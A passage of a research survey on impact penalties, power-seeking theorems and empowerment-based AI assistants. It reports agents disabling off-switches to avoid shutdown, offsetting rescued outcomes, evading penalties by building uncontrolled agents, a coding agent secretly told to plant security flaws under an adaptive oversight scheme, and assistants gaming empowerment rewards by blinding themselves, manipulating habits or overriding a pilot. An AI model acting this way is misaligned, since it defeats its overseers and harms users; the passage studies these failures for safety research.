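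The **inaction baseline** compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns reward for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the comparison world, a rescued vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With discounted reachability, the agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

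The **stepwise inaction baseline** compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. This baseline avoids both faults but can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. To catch such effects, the agent can simulate the world forward from the state after its action and the state after inaction, assuming it does nothing further, and compare the results along the way.

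Doing nothing isn't always a harmless default, however. Krakovna and colleagues note that a car left alone on a winding road would crash, so it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to specify without referring to the task. Some offsetting is also desirable. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it again. They add that undoing changes made long ago can be harmful, because other people may have made plans around them.

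### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth keeping. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with reward functions. They start from a designer who gives a factory robot the wrong reward, notices the mistake and corrects it. The correction is of little use if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs. The robot should therefore preserve its ability to pursue rewards nobody has given it yet, and the method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures that ability with a set of auxiliary rewards Rᵢ:

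R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent could collect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for Rᵢ. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Although the agent never pursues the auxiliary rewards, it is penalized when an action changes how well it could pursue them.

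In the six-cell grid, let γ = 0.9 and let three auxiliary rewards each equal 1 per step while a condition holds. A condition that holds forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and one that is d steps away is worth 10 × 0.9ᵈ.

| Auxiliary reward pays while | Stand still | Step right, into the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| the vase is whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| the agent is at bottom right | 7.29 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
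| the agent is at top left | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0 | 11.81 | 1.81 |

Dividing by 27.29, the total for standing still, gives 0.43 for breaking the vase and 0.07 for stepping down. Without a penalty, the goal is worth 0.9 by the straight route and 0.73 by the detour, so the agent breaks the vase. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalties come to 0.35 on the straight route and 0.15 on the detour. The straight route is then worth 0.55 and the detour 0.58, so the agent takes the detour.

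If the reward for a whole vase is left out, both first steps get the same penalty and the straight route again scores best. The auxiliary rewards must therefore depend on the vase. A random reward function, which gives each of the 11 states its own number, will nearly always do so if the state description includes the vase.

Because the penalty uses absolute change, it also applies when the agent becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Avoiding the shutdown would increase what it can attain under almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, Krakovna and colleagues observe that a penalty on all change can get in the way of improvements people want.

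### The five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared the full method with variants that each changed one design choice, with relative reachability, and with a standard agent that had no penalty.

| Gridworld | Behaviour to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner for good | standard |
| Damage | bumping into a person who is pacing | standard |
| Correction | disabling an off-switch | standard, relative reachability, AUP with a starting-state baseline, AUP penalising only decreases, AUP learned without a model |
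| Offset | rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | relative reachability, AUP with an inaction baseline |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

The full method passed all five gridworlds. It had a perfect model of each one and looked nine steps ahead. The version without a model learned by trial and error and compared only single steps, which explains its failure in Correction, where the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 per step while the agent is on, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The single-step comparison therefore penalizes the agent by only 1 for an action that gains it about 250.

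Relative reachability failed Correction because it penalised only losses, and Offset because it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with random rewards. The Correction result also depends on the implementation. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised against a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

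The random rewards worked surprisingly well. The default was 30, but five were enough in the Options gridworld. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that attainable values rise and fall together across rewards, so preserving attainable value for a few arbitrary rewards tends to preserve it for the right one too. The weight λ matters more than the number of rewards. Reaching the goal in these gridworlds ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so finishing the task earns 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

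Krakovna and others later gave a different reason for the same kind of penalty in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their method adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, and uses a baseline policy to remove the incentive to interfere. Credit for a future task can't exceed what the agent could have earned under the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi from the customer. According to Naiff and Goel, this method is equivalent to relative reachability when every action has only one possible result.

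### Larger worlds and a weight that adjusts itself

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond toy examples. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a set of game worlds in which patterns of cells grow, die and spread by fixed rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in these worlds with one auxiliary reward. They trained a network to compress screens from random exploration into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The agent's task was to create or remove certain cells, and the side-effect score measured how much the agent disturbed green patterns that its task reward ignored. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

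| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a static world | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells in a static world | about 75% | about the same |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A crude penalty on any difference from the starting state protected the green cells as well or better in the static worlds, though it earned less reward. In the world with random growth, it usually earned nothing. That supports penalising lost ability over penalising change. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers tested agents in the same worlds they had trained them in. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training worlds, and using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. When they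 raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

Choosing that weight is a general problem. The natural procedure, according to Naiff and Goel, is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. This assumes that some range of weights makes the agent both safe and useful, and that people would notice if the weight fell below that range. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also concluded that important problems with such penalties remained unsolved.

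Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the system runs. They keep AUP's sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replace the attainable values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. After each decision, the weight changes by a simple rule:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is 1 if the decision did harm and 0 if not, α is the harm rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05, one harmful decision raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, so the long-run harm rate settles at or below about one in 20. The proof covers even an adversarial sequence of situations, provided the default action is always safe and the overseers score every other action differently from the default.

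In a test on 300 software problems, a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to plant a security flaw. Without oversight, 55.0% of the chosen solutions carried a flaw and 29.0% solved the problem. With a target flaw rate of 5%, 5.0% carried a flaw and 14.3% solved the problem. Always taking the safe default solved 12.0%, so the agent lost most of its advantage over the default. In a text adventure game with a 15% target, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of game reward. The method needs someone to find out after each decision whether it did harm, and Overman and Bayati say it is better suited to controlling average rates of harm than to preventing rare catastrophes.

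### POWER

Impact measures compare two situations. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use attainable value to score a single one, by averaging it over a distribution of reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can obtain from state s. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, and a car that can reach any of four places in one step and stay there has 4/5. This is Kreps's value of a menu, with reward functions in place of future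 tastes. As when options are measured in bits, losing one option of two reduces the value more (by 0.17) than losing one of four (by 0.05).

The result depends on which rewards go into the average. If the passenger is certain to want only the clinic, a car that goes only to the clinic has a POWER of 1, and a car that goes everywhere except the clinic has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues point out that under a distribution that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

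To answer this, they consider every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose one state offers a copy of every option another offers, plus others. Then for each shuffle that gives the state with fewer options more POWER, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that gives the state with more options more POWER. The state with more options therefore has more POWER in at least as many shuffles as the other does. They use similar arguments to prove that for most reward functions, in this sense, an agent that maximises its average reward avoids being shut down.

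*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) stresses that "most" here refers to permutations of rewards over states. Real designers don't shuffle rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues accept that some permutations may be more likely than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that theorems with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the claim that power helps with nearly any goal. The shuffling argument has a further problem as a measure of human options. It gives equal weight to a passenger who wants to visit the disused quarry and one who needs the clinic, so it includes worthless options, as a simple count does.

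### Whose options the penalty protects

Naiff and Goel call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" measures because they track what the agent itself can attain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same objection to AUP and the future-task method. This is the central weakness in the case of the passenger in the driverless car.

Suppose the car has always driven wherever the passenger asked, and one morning it starts driving home whatever the request. The passenger's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0, but the car can still reach all four places. Reachability and attainable value are both maxima over the car's own policies, and obeying the passenger was only one of those policies, so neither measure penalizes the car for abandoning it. The car receives the same small penalty for driving home as it would if the passenger had asked to go there.

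Locking the doors with the passenger inside also incurs almost no penalty, because the car can unlock them at any time. Adding auxiliary rewards about the passenger doesn't help, because the car could still bring the passenger to the clinic, for example, whatever the passenger wants.

The penalties protect people in some cases. If the passenger has a switch that physically stops the car, AUP penalizes disabling it, because that increases what the car can attain. The penalties also discourage injuring the passenger, because the car would lose access to every state in which the passenger is well. But the gridworlds include people only as moving objects, and the SafeLife experiments don't model another agent.

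Naiff and Goel report Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent can avoid even the penalty for gaining ability by building a second agent that it doesn't control, because the extra ability then isn't its own. They add that a powerful enough agent could change the world drastically and still be able to reach every state it could reach before.

The most direct fix is to calculate reachability over the passenger's policies while holding the car's actual policy fixed. If the car always drives home, the reachability of three of the four destinations drops from 1 to 0, and the average loss is 0.75. This fix requires two changes to the earlier design. The baseline has to be a car that obeys, because a car that does nothing takes the passenger nowhere, and ignoring requests would incur no penalty when measured against it. The penalty on the passenger's options also has to count only losses, because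 penalising absolute changes would penalise the car for offering a fifth destination. The car's own abilities can keep the absolute penalty, which is there to stop it from avoiding shutdown.

*Be Considerate* (2021) goes in this direction by training agents to take account of the future welfare and continued agency of others, with an adjustable weight on others relative to the agent itself. It can distinguish between individuals, which matters because protecting the passenger's options may close off a bystander's. The car also needs a model of how the passenger behaves, like the one Heitzig and Potham use.

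Overman and Bayati's method could fix this without such a model, because an overseer can score anything. Their text-adventure test included an "Autonomy Guardian" among its five overseers. An overseer like this could penalize the car for ignoring a request, but only if it detects this and scores the action differently from the default.

A penalty can also compare facts about the world instead of measuring abilities. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalise the AI when those features depart from the baseline. One feature could be whether passengers arrive where they asked to go, though somebody would have to include it in the list. The AI could not avoid this penalty by building a second agent, since the penalty applies to the outcome whoever causes it.

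## Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment in games and simulators

Impact penalties discourage an AI from closing off options, but mostly the AI's own options. Salge and Polani made the person's control part of the robot's objective, and explored the idea mainly in small simulations. Two research groups later turned the idea into a training method, in which an assistant learns by trial and error from a reward that includes an estimate of the person's empowerment. The researchers then test whether the person does better with the assistant's help.

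### A copilot that keeps a lander steerable

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) illustrate the idea in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment") with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want B and opens only that one. A robot that raised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

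They train the assistant on this reward:

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h)

Here s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c_emp is the weight on that estimate.

E_human is difficult to compute. Training needs its value for every state the assistant visits, and if a real person takes part, needs it while they are playing. Exact calculation is slow even for one state because there are so many action sequences. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each state is also a separate optimisation that can't reuse the results for neighbouring states. Neural-network approximations existed in 2020, but Du and colleagues judged them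 too slow for training alongside people.

They therefore replaced empowerment with a rough proxy. From the current state, the program simulates several runs of random actions and takes the variance of their final states. Earlier work had counted the distinct final states instead, which doesn't work when positions are continuous, because nearly every run ends somewhere slightly different. On a simulated pendulum whose true empowerment is known, the proxy was correctly highest when the pendulum was upright.

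Unlike channel capacity, variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and it doesn't distinguish outcomes the person chose from outcomes that happened by chance. Suppose the driverless car serves four places spaced one kilometre apart along a road. The variance of a random destination is 1.25 square kilometres. If the car serves only two places ten kilometres apart, the variance rises to 25, while the passenger's empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. If the car goes back to the four places but ignores requests and picks one at random, the variance is 1.25 again, but the passenger's empowerment is 0 bits.

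Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is equally strong everywhere and weak compared with the effect of actions. A NeurIPS reviewer of *AvE* (2020) asked what would happen with a powered wheelchair. Using a pedestrian crossing nearly always gets the occupant to the other side, while crossing in the middle of traffic can end in many different ways, so the proxy might favour crossing in traffic.

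### Blocks in a grid

The world in the first experiment was small enough to count end states, so the proxy wasn't needed. A simulated person headed straight for a goal, but heavy blocks trapped them. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the goal was. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that kept a list of candidate goals and updated the probability of each one as the person moved. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

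| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
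| Raises the variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

The inference methods failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. An assistant that raised empowerment would have moved the block, because the block reduced the number of places the person could reach. The empowerment-raising assistant was slower than one with a short, correct list of goals, and took nearly twice as many steps when the person started in the centre.

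The grid suits the method because the person's only problem is a blocked path. Another reviewer of *AvE* noted that in both test environments, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal, and asked for tests where this is less true.

### Twenty people and a lander

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags at a random site. People find it very hard because the lander moves fast and the controls are crude. The researchers added a copilot that, following an earlier method for shared control, replaced the player's command only if it estimated that the command was worse than its own best choice by more than a set margin. The copilot earned reward for landing at the right site, but it couldn't see the site, only the lander's state and the player's last 20 commands.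 One version also received a bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten random runs from its current state.

They first trained copilots with simulated pilots, made by degrading a good automatic one. They tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10, and the best was 0.001. These are the percentages of successful landings with the best settings:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
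|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The error-prone pilot did slightly worse with the copilot that lacked the bonus than alone, but the copilot with the bonus nearly tripled the pilot's success rate.

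Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then took part in a user study. Each played 25 practice games, then 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers varied the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one. They had pretrained both copilots with the pilot that repeats its commands, and continued training them on each participant's play. On average, participants landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

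The survey results were less clear about whether people felt in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated "I had sufficient control over the lander's movement" 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. The only significant difference after the correction was on whether the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 with the bonus, 5.55 without). Participants still slightly agreed that the copilot with the bonus often overrode useful commands (4.5, against 5.35 without the bonus). According to their comments, it steadied and slowed the lander but left them with less control over the side thrusters. Most could use this to their advantage, because a slower lander is easier to steer to the site.

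The study shows that rewarding a copilot for this kind of spread can make a difficult vehicle easier to fly, but it is weaker evidence that the copilot was raising the *person's* control. As Du and colleagues describe it, the bonus depends on the lander's state and on what random thrusts would do from there, not on whether the copilot passes on the player's commands. A copilot that ignored the player could therefore get the same bonus. The rest of the design tied the copilot to the player's commands, through a limit on when it could override them and a landing reward it could earn reliably only by working out the site from them. Du and colleagues say that this reward makes the copilot infer the goal implicitly, so the copilot wasn't purely goal-agnostic. We can't tell from the study how a copilot with no landing reward would have done.

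### Estimating the information in a person's actions

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, object that measuring the spread of random runs becomes impractical in complex environments, and doesn't necessarily help people reach what they want. They reward the assistant for the person's effective empowerment, which is the information that the actions a person really takes carry about later states:

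E = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

The E on the right takes an average, aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. Larger numbers of steps are less likely, and the average is about ten when γ = 0.9. The measure uses only the person's actual behaviour, so the program can estimate it from a record of what happened, without searching for the best possible behaviour.

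The estimate relies on contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell true pairs from false ones. The method has four steps:

1. The assistant and the person act together while the program records the state, both their actions, and a state that followed some time later.
2. One network turns the state and both actions into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the later state. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. Training raises the score of each recorded pair and lowers the scores of mismatched pairs, made by combining one record's actions with another record's later state. After training, the score approximates log [P(s⁺ | state, both actions) / P(s⁺)], up to a constant.
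3. A third network learns the same task without seeing the person's action. Its score approximates log [P(s⁺ | state, assistant's action) / P(s⁺)].
4. The program subtracts the second score from the first. P(s⁺) cancels, and what remains is how much more likely the later state became once the person's action was known. The assistant receives this difference as its reward.

Suppose a passenger asks for each of the four destinations equally often and the car obeys. When the passenger says "clinic" and arrives there, a model that predicts the destination without the request gives the clinic a probability of 1/4, and one that uses the request gives it 1. The reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the car always drives home, both models predict home with certainty and the reward is 0. This score falls when the assistant stops responding to the person, unlike the spread of random runs.

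### Results with simulated partners

Myers and colleagues first tested their assistant in the same grid with blocks. With two blocks, it ended up about as good as the earlier assistant but learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, it earned much more reward than the earlier assistant, which did worse than one that acted at random. The method worked much better when both scores took the assistant's own action into account, especially with many blocks, probably because this makes it easier to separate the person's influence from the assistant's.

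The next experiments used Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. In one layout the partners must pass ingredients through a narrow space, and in another they work around a ring. The table shows the average game reward. "Reward inference" is an assistant that first tries to work out the person's reward from their behaviour.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
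|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for its partner to put an onion in a pot, then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It followed the partner's lead because that gave the partner's choice more influence.

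The new method did best in all three kitchens, outperforming the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The random assistant beat or roughly matched both of the other methods in every kitchen. The comparison doesn't include an assistant trained directly on the game's reward, which would have shown how much help was possible.

In these experiments, a simple program played the human's role in the grid, and a network trained to imitate human play did so in the kitchen. Myers and colleagues list the lack of human participants as a limitation, since real people may behave differently. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the same kind of objective to text and tested it with 18 people.

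### What the theorem assumes

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between their objective and what the person wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the person's discounted reward, averaged over all the goals they might have, and e is about 2.718. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If one action is worth 1 more than another, a person with β = 2 takes the better one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often, and a person with β = 0 chooses at random. For a given β, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum value of J.

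The proof assumes that the person chooses in this noisy but sensible way. It also assumes that the possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that no state is more likely to matter to the person than any other, that every state is reachable, and that γ is close enough to 1, which means the assistant looks far ahead. The theorem doesn't specify how close γ must be, and the assistant in the experiments used γ = 0.9.

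Each of these assumptions matters when the assistant helps a real person. Under the first, the disused quarry is as likely to be the passenger's goal as the clinic. The proof uses the second to conclude that the person's starting point makes no difference in the long run, which is false if something irreversible, such as a crash, can happen. Because J is an average over goals, the theorem gives no guarantee for a passenger whose goal is unusual.

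For fixed policies, the far future also stops depending on what the person does now as γ approaches 1. Any information the person's action still carries about that future must come from what it reveals about their goal, which shapes everything they do afterwards. If a passenger says "clinic" to a car that can't hear, then gets out and walks there, the word predicts where they end up even though it had no effect on the car. The proof therefore links the person's reward to how much their actions reveal about their goals, which is related to control but can exist without it.

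### Potential and effective empowerment

The measure introduced in 2005 and the one Myers and colleagues use can lead to opposite conclusions about the same situation. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates them using a distinction from Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis. Potential empowerment is the most information that any set of policies could send from a given state to later ones. Effective empowerment is the information that one particular set does send. The paper's example is a hiker on a mountain. An agent that maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because many trails start from it. A set of policies with high effective empowerment goes down the mountain, with each policy taking a different trail.

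If a car will take its passenger to any of four places, a passenger who always asks for home has 2 bits of potential empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment. A passenger who asks for home nine times out of ten and for the clinic otherwise has 0.47 bits of effective empowerment.

Effective empowerment improves on counting options because the quarry adds nothing to the score if the passenger never asks to go there. Myers and colleagues present this as a strength, since the assistant helps people reach the states they want instead of all states. But a passenger who always asks to go home scores 0 whether or not the car obeys, so the objective doesn't reward the car for obeying. It also doesn't reward keeping the road to the clinic open for the day this passenger falls ill, unless the car's training includes such days.

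The car can also raise effective empowerment by changing the passenger's habits. If it made trips home so slow that the second passenger asked for the clinic half the time, effective empowerment would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, though the passenger would be worse off. The *AvE* reviews include a similar worry about the older method, that an overly aggressive assistant could change how people behave. Potential empowerment doesn't reward changing habits, because it ignores them.

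Ji and colleagues prove that a state with high potential empowerment helps, in a limited sense, an agent whose goal is still unknown. In their setup, an agent learns a set of policies, then receives a randomly drawn reward and picks the best policy for it. If each state's reward is an independent random number centred on zero, with the same spread for every state, the agent's expected reward is at least about half the information its policies carry, measured with natural logarithms. In a simplified car with four destinations and nothing else, the information is ln 4 = 1.39, so the guaranteed expected reward is about 0.69. The passenger's actual expected reward from the best of the four is about 2.06.

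Their counterexamples matter more for human options. When positions are continuous, an agent can have an unlimited number of distinguishable policies that all end within a tiny area. Its empowerment then has no upper limit, but any reward that varies smoothly with position is almost the same for all of them. The 61 parking bays at the coast are a small version of this. The guarantee also fails when the agent is more likely to want some things than others, because empowerment can be arbitrarily high over states that hardly affect the reward. Even under the theorem's assumptions, a higher score doesn't always mean a better position, since two clearly distinct outcomes can carry more information than three overlapping ones that would serve an unknown goal better.

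Until recently, potential empowerment was also too hard to compute outside small worlds. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by training a set of distinguishable policies from each region the agent visits, and rewarding a second policy for moving to places where such policies work well. In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night, when enemies appear. They raised their own empowerment, and there was no person for them to assist. The researchers had to count only control over the agent's inventory, because otherwise the agent would also have sought control over its health and hunger, which could include learning to damage its own health.

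### Landing, and other things that end options

Both kinds of empowerment are high while many outcomes remain possible, but people often want to settle on one. A lander can reach many places from the air but only one once it is on the ground. A reviewer of *AvE* asked whether the bonus therefore gives the copilot a reason to prevent the landing, since runs that start near the site tend to end there and have little variance. Du and colleagues confirm that it can, reporting that the copilot overrode the player and hovered when they set the bonus's weight too high.

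An example with invented numbers shows how the weight on empowerment, c_emp, can make the copilot hover instead of landing. Suppose landing is worth 100 and ends the game, while each step of hovering earns c_emp times a variance of 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering indefinitely is worth 500 × 100 × c_emp. If c_emp is 0.001, that is 50, so the copilot lands. If c_emp is 0.01, it is 500, so the copilot hovers for as long as it can.

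Effective empowerment doesn't avoid the problem. *Active Inference* reports Polani's example of a footballer with the ball, who has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one sensible option, so the player's actual empowerment is smaller. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have some reason to keep the player in midfield. Myers and colleagues say this conflict between empowerment and a person's goals is perhaps the main risk of their method. They give the example of a family that decides to have a child, and so has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant should not stop them in order to preserve those choices.

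There are several replies, and they work in different cases. One is to discount the future more heavily, so that an endless series of small bonuses can't outweigh the landing. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the example, hovering at a weight of 0.01 is worth only 50, and the copilot lands. But heavy discounting also makes the assistant give little weight to help whose benefits come later, since a gain fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its value. When Myers and colleagues set the assistant's discount factor to 0, so that it considered only the immediate effect of each action, it did far worse in the grid than with 0.9.

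A second reply recommends the opposite, arguing that hovering looks good only because the game is short. A real lander would run out of fuel and crash, killing the pilot and ending all their options. An assistant that looked far enough ahead would therefore land the pilot safely to preserve their options in the years afterward. The horizon does affect which states score well. In a grid made of two rooms joined by a door, Ji and colleagues found that the door and the middle of each room all scored highly with a discount factor of 0.5, while the door stood out with a discount factor of 0.95.

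Looking further ahead helps when a commitment leads to more options later. It doesn't help a passenger who wants to catch the last ferry to an island and live there. The island offers fewer places to go than the mainland however far ahead the car looks, so the car's objective favors missing the ferry. In such cases the person accepts the loss of options because they value what they get, and an objective that leaves out their goals can't take that into account.

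The remaining reply is to bring goals back in. Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal works best when the candidates are few and include the right one, and they propose combining goal inference with empowerment. An assistant could infer the goal when the evidence is clear and protect the person's options when it isn't. Their lander copilot already combined a goal with empowerment, since the reward for landing outweighed the empowerment bonus at the weight they chose. But a combined assistant has to recognise when someone means to commit, and the goal-agnostic approach was meant to avoid errors in that judgement. Such errors could strand a passenger on the mainland or put someone on a ferry they only wanted to look at.

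### Risks in the choice of person and in what the assistant sees

Both systems are designed to help one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that helping one user can disempower a bystander. Myers and colleagues warn that developers should take care over whose empowerment they maximise, given how unequally power has been distributed in the past. They add that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that minimises someone's empowerment, which a politician could use against opponents.

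Their method also requires the assistant to see the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game, and assumes that both have the same view of the state. They warn that the assistant may earn reward without helping if it can restrict the information in its own observations.

This could happen because the formula measures what the person's action adds to what the assistant already knows, so an assistant that knows less can find the same action more informative. Suppose a passenger asks to go to work every weekday and to the coast every weekend, and the car obeys. If the car knows what day it is, it can predict the request, which then carries 0 bits. If the car switches off its calendar, it can only give "work" a probability of 5/7 and "coast" a probability of 2/7, so the request carries 0.86 bits on average. The car's score rises even though the passenger still goes to the same places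 on the same days.

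## A coding assistant trained to leave the real decisions to the user

Myers and colleagues trained their kitchen assistant by having it play many games with a partner, which would be slow and expensive with real people. In 2025 the same five researchers and Jens Tuyls found a way to train a language model towards a similar aim using only finished text, and tested it on assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. According to *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, such an assistant often proposes a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to fix because one part rests on a wrong assumption. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes what any programmer would write next and stops when the programmer has a choice to make.

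### Where the suggestion ends

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. The training method uses these estimates in four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Go through the tokens that came after the cut, multiplying together the probabilities that a language model gives them.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose product stays above a threshold of 2^−η, where η is a number the designer chooses.
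4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that stretch, and then stop, when it sees the text before the cut.

The method assumes that programmers would have accepted text they went on to write themselves, rather than having anyone accept or reject suggestions during training. The model that supplies the probabilities is given only the code so far, not the problem the program is meant to solve.

Suppose a programmer is counting the items in a shop that cost less than some limit. They have typed `for price`, and the finished program reads:

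```python
for price in prices:
    if price < limit:
        count += 1
```

With invented probabilities, the scores run as follows.

| Next piece of the program | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| `in` | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| `prices` | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| `:` and a new line | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| `if` | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| `price` | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| `<` | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| `limit` | 0.40 | 0.04 |

If η is 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, and the assistant learns to suggest `in prices:` and stop. The programmer can then choose whether to add up the prices, print them or test them. If η is 4, the threshold is 1/16, or about 0.06, and the suggestion continues through the `<` sign. The assistant has then decided that the program will look for low prices, and the programmer only fills in the limit. The researchers used 0.32 in their simulations and 4 with real users.

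A stop doesn't always mark a decision, because small uncertainties accumulate from token to token. With η at 0.32, a run of tokens that are each 98% likely ends after ten.

### Why predictable text counts as text without empowerment

The researchers connect this rule to effective empowerment, the measure behind the kitchen assistant. Here the person's action is the next token the programmer types, and the later state is the program as it will stand at some future point. Given the text so far:

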